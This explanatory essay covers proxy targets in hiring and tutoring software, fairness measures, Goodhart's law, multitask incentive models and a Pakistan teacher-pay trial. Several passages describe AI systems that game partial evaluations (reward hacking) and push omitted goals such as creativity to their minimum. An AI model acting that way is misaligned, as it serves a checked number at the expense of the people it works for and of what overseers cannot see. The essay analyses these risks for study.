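# Narrow targets in hiring and education AI: what happens to fairness, creativity and emotional development

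## What hiring and education systems are built to maximise

Employers use software to read résumés, score questionnaires and recorded interviews, and rank applicants. Schools use it to estimate what pupils know, choose their next exercises and mark their answers. Much of this software relies on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (Sheard, 2025), a study of Australian employers, cites estimates that about 30 per cent of Australian organisations and 42 per cent of companies worldwide use predictive AI in recruitment.

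Every hiring or education AI system needs a target, a quantity that its makers or buyers want it to raise or lower. People want a good colleague or a well-taught child, but neither can be measured directly, so builders use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The target usually leaves out fairness, creativity and emotional development, so these are omitted goals. Pursuing the target may not affect an omitted goal, or may even help it. When pursuing the target harms an omitted goal, the effect is called crowding out.

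### From application to shortlist

Hiring has four rough stages: sourcing (finding people who might apply), screening, interviewing and selection. Most of the dispute about AI concerns screening, because software can reject an application at that stage before anyone has read it. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the public websites of 18 vendors of screening tests in April 2019 and recorded how each built its product. The market has changed since then, but the basic construction is still a good guide to current products.

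A woman who applies for a sales job at a large retailer may be scored by a model built before she applied, using data on the retailer's existing staff. To build it, the vendor needs a measure of a good salesperson, and the retailer has to choose one from its records, such as sales figures, annual review scores or length of stay. Eight of the 18 vendors built tests using data on a client's own past and current employees, and vendors generally let the client choose the outcome. That outcome becomes the label, the value the model learns to predict for each employee. Existing staff then take the test, which may consist of questions, games or a recorded video interview, and the vendor fits a model that links their responses to their labels.

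The applicant now takes the same test. The model converts her responses into a score, say 71 out of 100, which roughly means that employees who gave similar responses tended to sell well. The retailer has set a threshold of 65, so she joins the shortlist and a recruiter opens her file. If the retailer had set it at 75, she would have been rejected before a recruiter opened her file.

People decided which employees to learn from, where to put the threshold and, most importantly, which outcome to predict. If the retailer had chosen to predict length of stay instead of sales, the woman's same answers would have received a different score. The data can't be used to determine which of those outcomes is the right one to predict.

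Large job platforms use a longer sequence of steps. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment systems, lists them as a request from the employer, a structured profile of requirements, a search that retrieves a pool of candidates, a filter, a ranking and a shortlist. Errors in early steps limit the later ones. A ranking program cannot shortlist a qualified person whom the search missed, and a filter may count missing information against a candidate, for instance when a résumé does not mention a work permit. Since 2023 developers have added large language models, programs that read and write ordinary prose, to compare candidates and draft messages. Some newer systems also hold interviews or search the open web. Candidates on the shortlist still have to be ranked, and somebody still decides what the ranking is meant to achieve.

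### From one exercise to the next

A tutoring program runs a shorter feedback loop many times an hour. When an eleven-year-old practises adding fractions, for example, the program estimates the probability that he has mastered the skill, updates that estimate after each answer, and uses it to choose what he sees next.

One long-established way of doing this is Bayesian knowledge tracing. It needs four numbers for each skill: the starting probability that the pupil knows it, the chance that a pupil who knows it slips and answers wrongly, the chance that a pupil who does not know it guesses right, and the chance of learning it during an exercise. Suppose these are 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The boy answers correctly. The probability that he knows the skill becomes

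(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75,

and the allowance for learning lifts it to about 0.78. A second correct answer takes it to roughly 0.95 and a third to 0.99. If the developer has set mastery at 0.97, the program moves him on to multiplying fractions after the third. A wrong answer at the start would have cut the estimate to about 0.17 and brought up more practice or a hint.

A developer chose the target before the arithmetic began, by deciding that mastery means a high chance of answering this type of question correctly and by writing the questions. Another developer could choose exercises to raise pupils' predicted scores on the end-of-year examination, or to keep pupils in the program for longer. Developers make the same decision when they train a tutor that runs on a language model. They may reward replies that lead to a correct next answer, that pupils rate highly, or that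 experienced teachers judge to be good teaching, and these choices can produce rather different tutors. The calculation above leaves out whether the boy tried a method of his own and whether he would willingly work on fractions again.

### The usual targets

Speed and cost come first in most discussions of hiring software. Chandad's *Transformations in Talent Acquisition* (2026) surveyed 423 human resources professionals and used time to hire, cost per hire and resource allocation as examples of recruitment efficiency. Time to hire is the number of days between a candidate entering the process and accepting the job. It appeals to employers because the personnel system already records the date of each step, an empty post costs money, and a manager can see an improvement within weeks, whereas the quality of a hire may take years to show.

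Vendors advertise savings in time and money. Sheard notes that the video interview company HireVue claims on its website that some clients cut time to hire by 90 per cent and cost per interview by 50 per cent. These figures are the company's own and cover only speed and cost, so a firm could achieve both while hiring better people, worse people or the same people.

Job platforms use other measures: clicks, replies and applications. Zhao and Wei explain that clicks are attractive because they are frequent, which gives a model plenty to learn from, although each one is weak evidence of a good match. Offers and hires are stronger evidence but arrive late and in small numbers. Developers often train models on several of these signals together.

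Some hiring products are openly designed to find people who resemble current staff. Two of the vendors that Raghavan and colleagues reviewed, Good & Co. and Teamscope, offered tools for finding people who fit an existing team, and Good & Co. advertised a way to "[r]eplicate your top performers". This may seem sensible to an employer who already has good staff. But any model that learns what success looks like from current employees will tend to favour people like them, even if nobody asks for that.

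Hiring yield is the share of interviewed applicants whom the employer hires. If a firm interviews 50 people and hires 10, its yield is 20 per cent. Interviews take up highly paid employees' time, so a screening tool is valuable if it lets through fewer applicants with no real chance of being hired. The firm can also count the result exactly.

Education systems have similar targets. Every exercise produces data on correct answers. Test scores allow comparison between pupils and between schools, and parents and ministries already understand them. Time on task, the minutes a pupil spends working in the program, is even easier to collect, and companies can also use it to check whether customers use what they bought. *Transiciones tecnológicas y los límites de la inferencia en sistemas educativos adaptativos* (Paz, 2026), a theoretical article on educational indicators, adds the measures that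 universities watch: completion rates, time to a degree, engagement, and scores that warn of a student at risk.

### Why the labels are proxies

Each of these numbers can move for reasons that have little to do with the goal behind it.

| Target | Something else that can move it |
|---|---|
| Time to hire | A narrower search, or fewer checks |
| Cost per hire | Less recruiter time for each applicant |
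| Clicks and replies | Position on the page, or a flattering message |
| Resemblance to current staff | Whom the firm happened to hire before |
| Hiring yield | The tastes of the interviewers |
| Correct answers | Hints, copied work or easier exercises |
| Test scores | Practice with the format of the test |
| Time on task | Confusion, or a window left open |

Many systems learn from records of past hires, which depend on both what applicants offered and whom the employer chose. If a firm received 100 applications from men and 100 from equally able women, and hired 20 of the men and 10 of the women, a model that accurately predicts "hired" on these records will give men, on average, twice the probability it gives women. The model would do well on the firm's own test, but the more closely it fits the records, the more closely it reproduces the firm's past preference for men.

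Switching the target from past hires to job performance helps only partly. Raghavan and colleagues point out that job evaluations can be biased against minorities, and that a firm has no performance data on the people it rejected. A firm that rejected every applicant without a degree cannot tell from its records how well those applicants would have performed. A vendor can pool data from many clients to cover a wider range of people and make the estimates more stable, but the model may then fit the particular job less well.

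Missing data cause a similar problem. Zhao and Wei list four possible reasons why a platform might record no application from a qualified engineer: the engineer never saw the advertisement, saw it and was not interested, expected a rejection, or was unsuitable. A model that treats every missing application as a poor match learns partly from the platform's earlier decisions about which advertisements to show to whom.

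In tutoring, too, a correct answer may reflect either knowledge or help. If the boy in the fractions example has a chatbot open in another window, his chance of answering correctly without knowing the skill might be 0.9 instead of 0.2. A correct answer is then equally likely whether or not he knows the skill, so the estimate that he knows it should stay at 0.4, apart from the small allowance for learning. The program's arithmetic is correct, but because it still assumes a guess rate of 0.2, it reports 0.78 and moves him on after two more such answers.

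A measure is reliable if the same pupil gets much the same score on two occasions, and valid if the score measures what it claims to measure. Paz argues that an indicator can stay reliable while its meaning changes, because students behave differently as technology changes what is easy or worthwhile. For example, a student who stays enrolled but hands in nothing counts as a failure in the statistics. Paz says such students have often chosen to put their effort elsewhere, and warns against treating this as a loss of ability. That seems too generous as a general rule, since some of these students are in real difficulty, but the indicator alone cannot distinguish the two groups.

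Recruiters who go by instinct also rely on proxies, often without writing them down, and defenders of algorithmic tests point this out with some justification. *Fairness and bias in algorithmic hiring* (2025), a multidisciplinary survey, leaves open whether such tools can be less biased than the low-tech methods they replace.

### What the records leave out

A school's computer records when a pupil answers a question and whether the answer is correct. It has no comparable record of creativity. A program that checks against one stored answer may mark an original solution wrong, and even human judges need to know what the other pupils produced before they can call something original. Psychologists have tests for creativity, but how much those tests capture is disputed.

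Socio-emotional development, meaning growth in traits such as curiosity, empathy, self-control and love of learning, is also awkward to use as a target because it happens slowly. A tutoring company that adjusts its product every few weeks cannot wait to see whether a child still reads for pleasure at fifteen. Teachers' ratings and children's self-reports give earlier evidence, but they take time to collect and depend on who is answering.

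Companies sell scores for such traits. In 2019 the vendor Koru scored applicants on seven qualities, including "grit", and 8 and Above profiled more than 60 traits from a video. It is hard to establish the construct validity of such scores, the degree to which they measure the qualities they are named after. Raghavan and colleagues observe that a developer can check a new measure of grit only against other psychological tests, and that different tests of the same trait do not agree perfectly. Adding an omitted goal to the target may therefore just add another proxy.

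Fairness is also hard to record, because a single rejected application looks the same on file whether or not the process was fair. To see a pattern, an employer needs to know the outcomes of many applicants and which groups they belong to. Sheard notes that employers typically hold less data on workers with disabilities, and that this data is often incomplete. Employers also need to decide what they mean by fairness.

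### What fairness can mean in selection

One meaning of fairness is equal selection rates. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and a program shortlists 30 from A and 21 from B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, here 21 per cent divided by 30 per cent, or 0.70. The four-fifths rule, a guideline in the United States, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. If the program still shortlisted 30 people from A, it would have to shortlist at least 24 from B to reach 0.8.

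Fairness can also mean treating equally qualified people equally. Suppose 50 applicants from A and 35 from B meet the requirements of the job, and everyone on the shortlist is qualified. A qualified applicant from either group then has a 60 per cent chance of being shortlisted (30 out of 50, 21 out of 35), so the program is fair by this standard even though it fails the four-fifths rule. Adding three people from B satisfies the rule but gives qualified applicants from B a 69 per cent chance, against 60 for A. The American Psychological Association's principles for personnel selection are closer to this second view. They reject the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes and look instead for tests that systematically over- or under-predict for one group.

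However, this depends on the figure of 35 being accurate. If it comes from performance reviews biased against group B, and the true number is 50, then qualified people from B actually had a 42 per cent chance of being selected. Equal selection rates are practical because anyone can compute them without first having to trust a measure of who is qualified.

Fairness can also mean respect for the applicant. Zhao and Wei draw on the theory of organisational justice, which covers whether the questions relate to the job, whether people have a real opportunity to show what they can do, and whether the employer is consistent, explains itself and treats them respectfully. A program could satisfy both numerical standards and still reject people in seconds without giving a reason, which selection rates don't measure. It could also shut out an applicant with a disability who needs the test in another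 form, and this would show up only if the employer counted the people who gave up.

American law mostly compares outcomes and examines the reasons for them. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This includes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of one of these categories, and disparate impact, which means using a procedure that looks neutral but selects one group much less often. An employer can defend such a procedure by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business, but may still lose if the plaintiff shows that a less unequal alternative would have worked as well. The four-fifths rule, from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, is a rule of thumb for when a gap in selection rates is large enough to matter.

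The four-fifths rule shaped what vendors offered. Raghavan and colleagues found that every company that made concrete statements about bias referred to it and to equal outcomes. The guidelines ask an employer to validate a test only if it has a disparate impact, so a test that passes the four-fifths rule saves the employer a good deal of legal work, and nobody may have to show that the test predicts anything.

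The rule's official standing is now weak. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then listed their withdrawal among its plans. It projects final action in November 2026, with the withdrawal taking effect in January 2027. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that withdrawal would leave the statute's disparate-impact provisions in place, and that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still use them. Employers could also still calculate the impact ratio without the guidelines.

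### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two maxims describe what can happen when people start working towards a numerical target. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, while writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more broadly, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Campbell's law comes from the American social scientist Donald Campbell's work on evaluating social programmes in the 1970s. Paz cites the 1979 version, which holds that the more heavily decisions depend on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law concerns the loss of information, while Campbell's also covers damage to the activity itself, which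 brings it closer to crowding out. For example, a school that drills for the test may end up with a misleading score and less time for everything else.

Cheating is only one cause of this result. People also respond sensibly to what others reward, which Paz treats as a structural feature of schools and universities, present even where everyone is honest. In hiring, for example, a polished cover letter once took some effort, but a language model can now write one in a few seconds. Zhao and Wei warn of a loop in which applicants submit text written by a model and automated evaluators come to prefer it. An optimising program can also exploit the gap between proxy and goal without anyone trying to game it, because the program searches for whatever raises the number. Neither law specifies how much pressure a measure can bear before it fails, or when the goals outside it must suffer. Economists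 and computer scientists have tried to answer those questions with formal models.

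## When pursuing a measured goal harms the unmeasured ones

Around 1990, Americans were arguing over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests left out, including curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to speak and write well. The opponents preferred a fixed salary. The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with this dispute and presents a model in which the opponents can be right.

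Their model belongs to principal-agent theory, which studies how one party (the principal, here a school) can get another (the agent, here a teacher) to serve its interests when it cannot see everything the agent does. In the standard models, the agent had a single task, so the principal only had to get enough effort out of her. With two tasks, the principal also has to consider how she divides her effort between them.

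### A teacher with two tasks

The teacher puts effort e₁ into basic skills and e₂ into higher-order thinking. The school values both but can test only basic skills, so it sees a score x, equal to e₁ plus random error. It pays her a salary β plus a bonus of α per point, for a total of β + αx. Effort has a personal cost C, and she chooses e₁ and e₂ to maximize her expected pay minus C.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people may enjoy work up to a limit, and so do some of it without a bonus. Suppose the teacher's limit is 40 hours a week, and an hour of either task tires her equally. On a fixed salary she works 40 hours and has no reason to prefer either task, so she divides her time as the school asks, perhaps 20 hours on each.

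With a bonus, an hour the teacher spends on basic skills earns her α, while an hour on thinking skills earns nothing and takes the same effort. She therefore gains most by moving all her hours from thinking skills to basic skills. Since extra hours now pay, she may also work 45 hours instead of 40. The school gets more work and better scores, but she has stopped teaching the children to think. If the school considers thinking skills essential, so that basic skills alone are worth nothing to it, even a tiny bonus is worse than none.

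Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat fee is the best contract for a builder renovating a house when the owner can check whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) drew the lesson that an employer may do best to attach no reward even to work that it can measure perfectly.

Few jobs are so extreme. Usually an extra hour on one task takes away only part of an hour from another, and the general version of the model allows for this. With no reward for thinking skills, the teacher works on them until a further hour would be a burden. If she then does an extra hour of basic skills, she cuts her effort on thinking skills by C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ hours. Here C₁₂ is the amount by which an hour on one task raises the cost of a further hour on the other, and C₂₂ is the amount by which an hour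 on thinking skills raises the cost of the next hour on thinking skills. If an extra hour of basic skills is worth B₁ to the school and an extra hour of thinking skills B₂, the best bonus with an error-free test is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂),

which is the value of the extra hour minus the value of whatever it displaced. Random error in the test brings the best bonus closer to zero, because the school must compensate a cautious teacher for the risk in her pay.

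Suppose B₁ is 1 and each extra hour spent on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking skills. If the two are equally valuable, the best bonus is 0.5. If thinking skills are worth twice as much, it is 0. If they are worth three times as much, it is −0.5, so in theory the school should penalise high scores. In practice, the best bonus in that case is 0, because a teacher could easily avoid the penalty by letting scores drop.

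C₁₂ can also be negative. Teaching children to read fluently may make it easier to teach them to argue about what they have read. Economists call such tasks complements, and call tasks that compete substitutes. If each hour of teaching basic skills also adds half an hour's worth of thinking skills, and the two are equally valuable, the best bonus rises to 1.5. The two sides in the teacher-pay dispute could therefore accept the same model and still disagree because they expect different signs for C₁₂, which only evidence from classrooms can settle.

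Drilling for a test can crowd out other teaching even when the resulting score is an accurate measure of basic skills. This problem is easy to confuse with a corrupted score. Holmström describes cheating in the public schools of Atlanta, where investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 competency test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. Correcting answers makes the score false, but it takes little time and need not reduce anybody's creativity.

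Employers can also avoid the problem by splitting the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a firm should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weak ones. A school that assigns drills to software and discussion to a salaried teacher does something similar. This protects discussion only if the two jobs are separate and the school does not use discussion time for drills.

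Some evidence from business fits the model. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents was how hard it was to measure individual sales. Fast-food companies let franchise owners keep at least 90 per cent of any extra sales but typically gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit incentive. These facts about which contracts firms choose suggest that managers fear crowding out, but they don't show how often it happens.

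### From employees to software

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, to an incomplete contract. The comparison with an employee is useful even though software earns no salary and does not enjoy its work. Designers leave things out of the reward function because they did not think of them, find them too costly to include, do not know how to score them, or plan to add them later. The paper treats bias in machine learning as this kind of problem, including the task of choosing between job applicants on ability and not on gender or race.

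People often fill the gaps in a contract without being told to. A farmer who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas knows from law and custom that the peas can't be rotten, even if this isn't in the contract. A teacher whose bonus depends on test scores may likewise keep teaching untested skills, such as essay writing, out of professional pride. A program that learned only from test scores has no such habits, although a language model trained on a lot of human writing may have learned something like them.

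*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) puts this difference into Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework. In its model, an AI divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its output, and its evaluators check only some of them. A number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation drives the AI's behaviour, and goals that the AI has absorbed drive the rest.

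Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, only one is checked, and the result in each grows with the square root of the effort. The ideal division of 100 units of effort is then 50 each. With λ at 0.5 and a reward that weights the checked quality at its true value, the AI gives the checked quality 80 units and the unchecked one 20. With λ at 0.9, the division is about 99 to 1. Total value falls from 14.1 under the ideal division to 13.4 when λ is 0.5 and 10.9 when λ is 0.9.

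Wang and Huang prove that an unchecked quality never gets more effort than the ideal, and normally gets less, whenever the evaluation has some influence. They call this distortion inevitable, which is true within their model, but the result compares the AI's choice with a perfect division of effort. If the unchecked quality received only 10 units before the AI arrived, 20 units under the AI is an improvement. Whether crowding out occurs depends on the starting point and how far the optimisation goes.

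### An AI that knows only part of the goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models that process from its starting point. It describes the world by a list of attributes, which are things people value and want more of. In a school, these might be test skill, creativity and kindness. Each attribute has a minimum, and a resource constraint limits the possible combinations because increasing any attribute uses time, money or attention. The AI receives a target, called the proxy utility, that rises with some attributes and leaves out the others. The AI then changes the world step by step until the target is as high as it can go.

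Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If creativity, which the target omits, were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on test skill. That would raise the target, so the state would not be final. A thorough search is enough to produce this result, even if the AI has no hostility to creativity.

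Suppose, for example, that a class has test skill t and creativity c, neither of which can fall below 0, and that limited resources require t² + c² ≤ 100. Because of the squares, each additional point of either attribute uses more resources than the last. The class starts at t = 3 and c = 5, which uses 34 of the 100 units, and the program's target is to raise t.

| Stage | Test skill | Creativity | Value if both count equally | Value if creativity counts double |
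|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| No slack left | 8.66 | 5 | 13.66 | 18.66 |
| Target at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At first the program can use the 66 units that nobody was using. Test skill climbs to 8.66, creativity stays at 5, and everyone is better off. After that, test skill can rise only if creativity falls. Creativity initially falls by about 1.7 points for each point of test skill gained, and this rate keeps increasing. Over the whole second stage, the class loses 5 points of creativity and gains 1.34 points of test skill.

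The class can end up better or worse off than it began, depending on how much creativity matters relative to test skill. If the two count equally, total value rises from 8 to 13.66 and then falls to 10, still above where it started. If creativity counts double, value rises from 13 to 18.66 and then falls to 10, a clear loss. The class ends up worse off whenever a point of creativity is worth more than 1.4 points of test skill. Creativity falls to zero in both cases, so test skill can crowd it out completely and still leave people better off by their own standards.

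The second theorem gives two conditions under which full pursuit of an incomplete target will eventually bring total value down to any chosen level, however low, or below it. The first is that the states which are both possible and at least that good form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure compactness. The second condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse. Without compactness, some incomplete target can be pursued to the limit while value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

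In the example, creativity stops falling at 0, and total value never ends below 10. The class can therefore end up worse off if it starts at 13, but not if it starts at 8. The theorem's conclusion that people end up "arbitrarily worse off" requires an omitted goal that can become arbitrarily bad, which a creativity score probably can't. A child's well-being might fall a long way, and the minimum is very bad for a group that a hiring program shuts out completely.

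### Changing the target along the way

In practice, people can change an AI's target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study what happens when a person watches the AI and replaces its target at regular intervals. Their rule ranks attributes by what they call sensitivity, which is the value people would gain from a little more of an attribute, divided by the resources needed to provide it. Under their rule, the person puts the most sensitive attributes into the target and changes them when the ranking changes.

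If both attributes count equally, test skill is the right target at the start because its sensitivity is 0.17, compared with 0.10 for creativity. By the time the slack runs out, the sensitivity of test skill has fallen to 0.06, while that of creativity is still 0.10. A teacher who checks at that point should switch the target to creativity. The program then trades some test skill for creativity, and value rises from 13.66 towards its maximum of 14.14, which it reaches when both attributes are at 7.07. If creativity counts double, it should be the target from the start.

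Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each such step improves matters as long as the AI stays close to the state the person last checked and is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when it needs the resources. An inefficient AI could sacrifice a lot of creativity for almost no gain in test skill. If the AI might do this, the only safe policy in their model is to switch it off at once.

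A second proposed remedy is to forbid the AI from changing any omitted attribute. In the example, this stops the program at 8.66 and 5, with a value of 13.66, close to the best possible. If creativity counts double, the value is only 18.66, when 22.36 was possible.

Both remedies require someone to know the state of the omitted attributes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the person updating the target can see them. Schools leave creativity out of targets largely because they cannot measure it well, so they lack the information the remedies need. They may also notice slow changes, such as a loss of interest in reading, too late for a new target to help. Still, a measure too rough to use as a target may be good enough to alert a school to a serious problem.

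### When the unmeasured goals survive

The first theorem assumes that reducing creativity always frees something that can be used to meet the target. This may not hold if creative pupils also do better in the test. Suppose the test gives credit for original answers, so that each point of creativity adds three quarters of a mark and each point of test skill adds one. A program that maximises marks then ends with test skill at 8 and creativity at 6, up from 5, even though nobody made creativity a goal. If each point of creativity added only half a mark, creativity would fall slightly, to about 4.5.

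Wang and Huang acknowledge this effect and say that imperfect links between qualities weaken the distortion without removing it. That is true by their standard, since 6 is below the ideal of 7.07. But the comparison with 5 matters more to a parent who wants to know whether the program made the class less creative.

The qualities of an AI's own output can also depend on each other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) makes this point when comparing its model with economists' substitutes and complements. Training an AI tutor to give clear explanations may also make it more patient, or more inclined to hand over the answer.

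If a firm fills a shortlist of 30 places from two groups, a gain for one group is a loss for the other. Fairness and accuracy can still improve together. If the firm has been overlooking able applicants because their résumés are unconventional, better prediction could raise its hiring yield and narrow the gap between the groups. The same improvement would widen the gap if the firm's target rewards resemblance to its current staff.

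While there is slack, a measured goal can be improved without harming the omitted ones. Many firms could cut their time to hire by reading applications sooner, with no loss to anyone. Once they have removed the idle days, further cuts have to come from a shorter search or fewer checks. If the target has no upper limit, a program will eventually use up the slack. A target capped at a "good enough" level is safer. If the school in the example had capped its target for test skill at 8, an efficient program would have stopped there with creativity still at 5.

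Stopping early works for the same reason. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* about very capable agents that pursue a fixed target defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, random behaviour is harmless but useless, extreme competence is catastrophic, and the right amount of capability in between produces valuable results. These catastrophes require far more capability than a program needs to choose fractions exercises. But in the t and c example, results are also best partway through optimisation, and a better optimiser would pass that point sooner.

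### How errors in the measure behave

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) consider the total error in the measure rather than the separate attributes. They write the measure M as the true goal G plus an error, then study what happens to G as one selects a smaller and smaller group with the highest M. For example, an employer might narrow its interviews from the top tenth of applicants to the top hundredth.

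The answer depends on how common very large errors are. They are extremely rare under a normal distribution, or bell curve. If test scores and job performance both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, the top tenth of applicants by score will perform on average 0.88 standard deviations above the applicant average, and the top hundredth 1.33 above it. Within these groups the score becomes a poor guide to who is best, but selecting more strictly still brings in better performers on average.

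Power-law errors have heavy tails, so huge errors turn up more often. If the answers to a hiring test leak to a few applicants, most people in the top half will still have earned their scores, but most of the top handful will have had the answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law, the quality of those selected first rises and then falls as selection gets stricter, until it is back at the average of all applicants, which the firm could get by choosing at random.

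They give a rough limit on how selective a firm can safely be in this case. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal, selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counter-productive. For a correlation of 0.9 the limit is about half, and for 0.99 it is 14 per cent. To take the top 1 per cent safely, a firm would need a correlation of 0.99995, which no hiring test approaches.

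These results assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop that assumption and distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as selection on the measure gets stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum |
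| Benign | The measure becomes uninformative, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

When the goal and the error jointly follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign even if the two are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to go with low values of the goal. There the outcome is strong, and surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the tails are lighter. An answer-giving chatbot could create such a link in a school if the pupils who understand least copy the most.

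A target can be unsafe even when its errors have thin tails. In the t and c example, the gap between the target and total value is the creativity term, which can never exceed 10 points. The errors therefore have no long tail, yet value falls as soon as the slack is gone. The gap is tied to the goal because the program closes it by destroying creativity, which people want.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from this mathematics that nobody can tell in advance when optimising a proxy will start to harm the true goal. To do so, developers would have to write down the true goal, and if they could, they would not need a proxy. Maier and colleagues therefore argue for limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI as a matter of principle. Their argument is weaker for a tutor or a hiring test, because people can check for damage while it is in use. A school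 may be unable to predict when drill will begin to harm curiosity, but it can test a sample of pupils each term and cut back on drill if curiosity drops.

### What would count as evidence

The models lead to fairly definite expectations about what researchers should see if crowding out is happening.

| Observation | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The target rises and an omitted goal falls, compared with a similar group that did not pursue the target | Crowding out |
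| The fall grows as the reward or the optimisation gets stronger | Crowding out, with less room for other explanations |
| Time moves from untested to tested work | The mechanism is present, though the harm still needs measuring |
| Both goals rise, compared with a similar group | No crowding out at that level of pressure |
| The omitted goal holds steady in a study large enough to detect a fall | Slack, or goals that support each other |
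| The omitted goal falls equally in both groups | Some other cause |
| Scores rise on the usual test but not on a new one | A corrupted measure, with or without crowding out |

A comparison group matters because creativity or fairness may change for reasons unrelated to the target. If curiosity declines after a school introduces a tutoring program, the school cannot tell without a comparison group whether the program, the pupils' age or a new timetable was responsible. Random assignment creates the best comparison group, and a trial in Pakistan used it to study paying teachers based on test scores.

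The level of pressure matters just as much. A researcher who studied the class in the example only while test skill rose from 3 to 8.66 would correctly report no harm to creativity, while one who studied it only as test skill rose from 8.66 to 10 would correctly report severe harm. A finding of no harm from a mild incentive or a short trial is therefore weak evidence that a stronger incentive would be harmless, unless the study also shows that slack remains or that the two goals support each other. Likewise, harm under a very strong incentive does not prove that a weak one would do any damage.

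## Studies in schools: test-score pay for teachers and AI help for pupils

In *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, Andrabi and Brown (2025) ran an 18-month trial in 234 private schools in one large school system in Pakistan, randomly assigning how each school set teachers' raises. The trial involved no AI, but it shows what people do when a test score becomes their target. It therefore tests the multitask model on teachers, whose pay started the argument.

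### Three ways to set a teacher's raise

In the comparison schools, every teacher got a 5 per cent raise. In the other schools, raises ran from 0 to 10 per cent and depended on a teacher's rank among colleagues at the same school. The top tenth of teachers got a 10 per cent raise, the next three tenths got 7 per cent, the large middle group got 5 per cent, and roughly the bottom 15 per cent of teachers got 2 per cent or nothing.

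Some of these schools ranked teachers by their pupils' progress in tests. The researchers compared each pupil with everyone in the school system who had started at the same level, so a teacher of weak pupils could still come first. Other schools ranked teachers by how a manager, usually the principal or vice-principal, rated them. Managers wrote down four to ten criteria before the year began, such as improving pupils' spoken English or helping with an after-school event, and had complete discretion over the final rating. Both schemes offered the same money and the same degree of competition, so any difference in results should come from what each scheme rewarded.

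The contracts ran through 2018, and the research team tested the pupils in January 2019. Both schemes had raised test scores by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with flat raises, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 54th percentile. Pupils also did better on questions from international tests and on material from the previous year, which their teachers had little reason to rehearse. So scores under test-score pay rose because pupils had learned more, not because teachers had inflated them.

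The team also gave pupils a questionnaire on love of learning, ethical behaviour, global citizenship and inquisitiveness. These were the school system's own goals, which it had already asked teachers to develop and displayed on classroom walls. The questions came from existing instruments, including a scale of children's sympathy and a curiosity questionnaire. Earlier research had linked answers to such questions with finishing school, going to college and taking part in civic life. Pupils also reported whether they disliked their school or wanted to leave it.

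The table gives the effect of each scheme in standard deviations, compared with flat raises.

| Outcome | Test-score pay | Manager-rated pay |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Love of learning | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Ethical behaviour | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Global citizenship | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Inquisitiveness | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Dislike of school | +0.09 | −0.03 |

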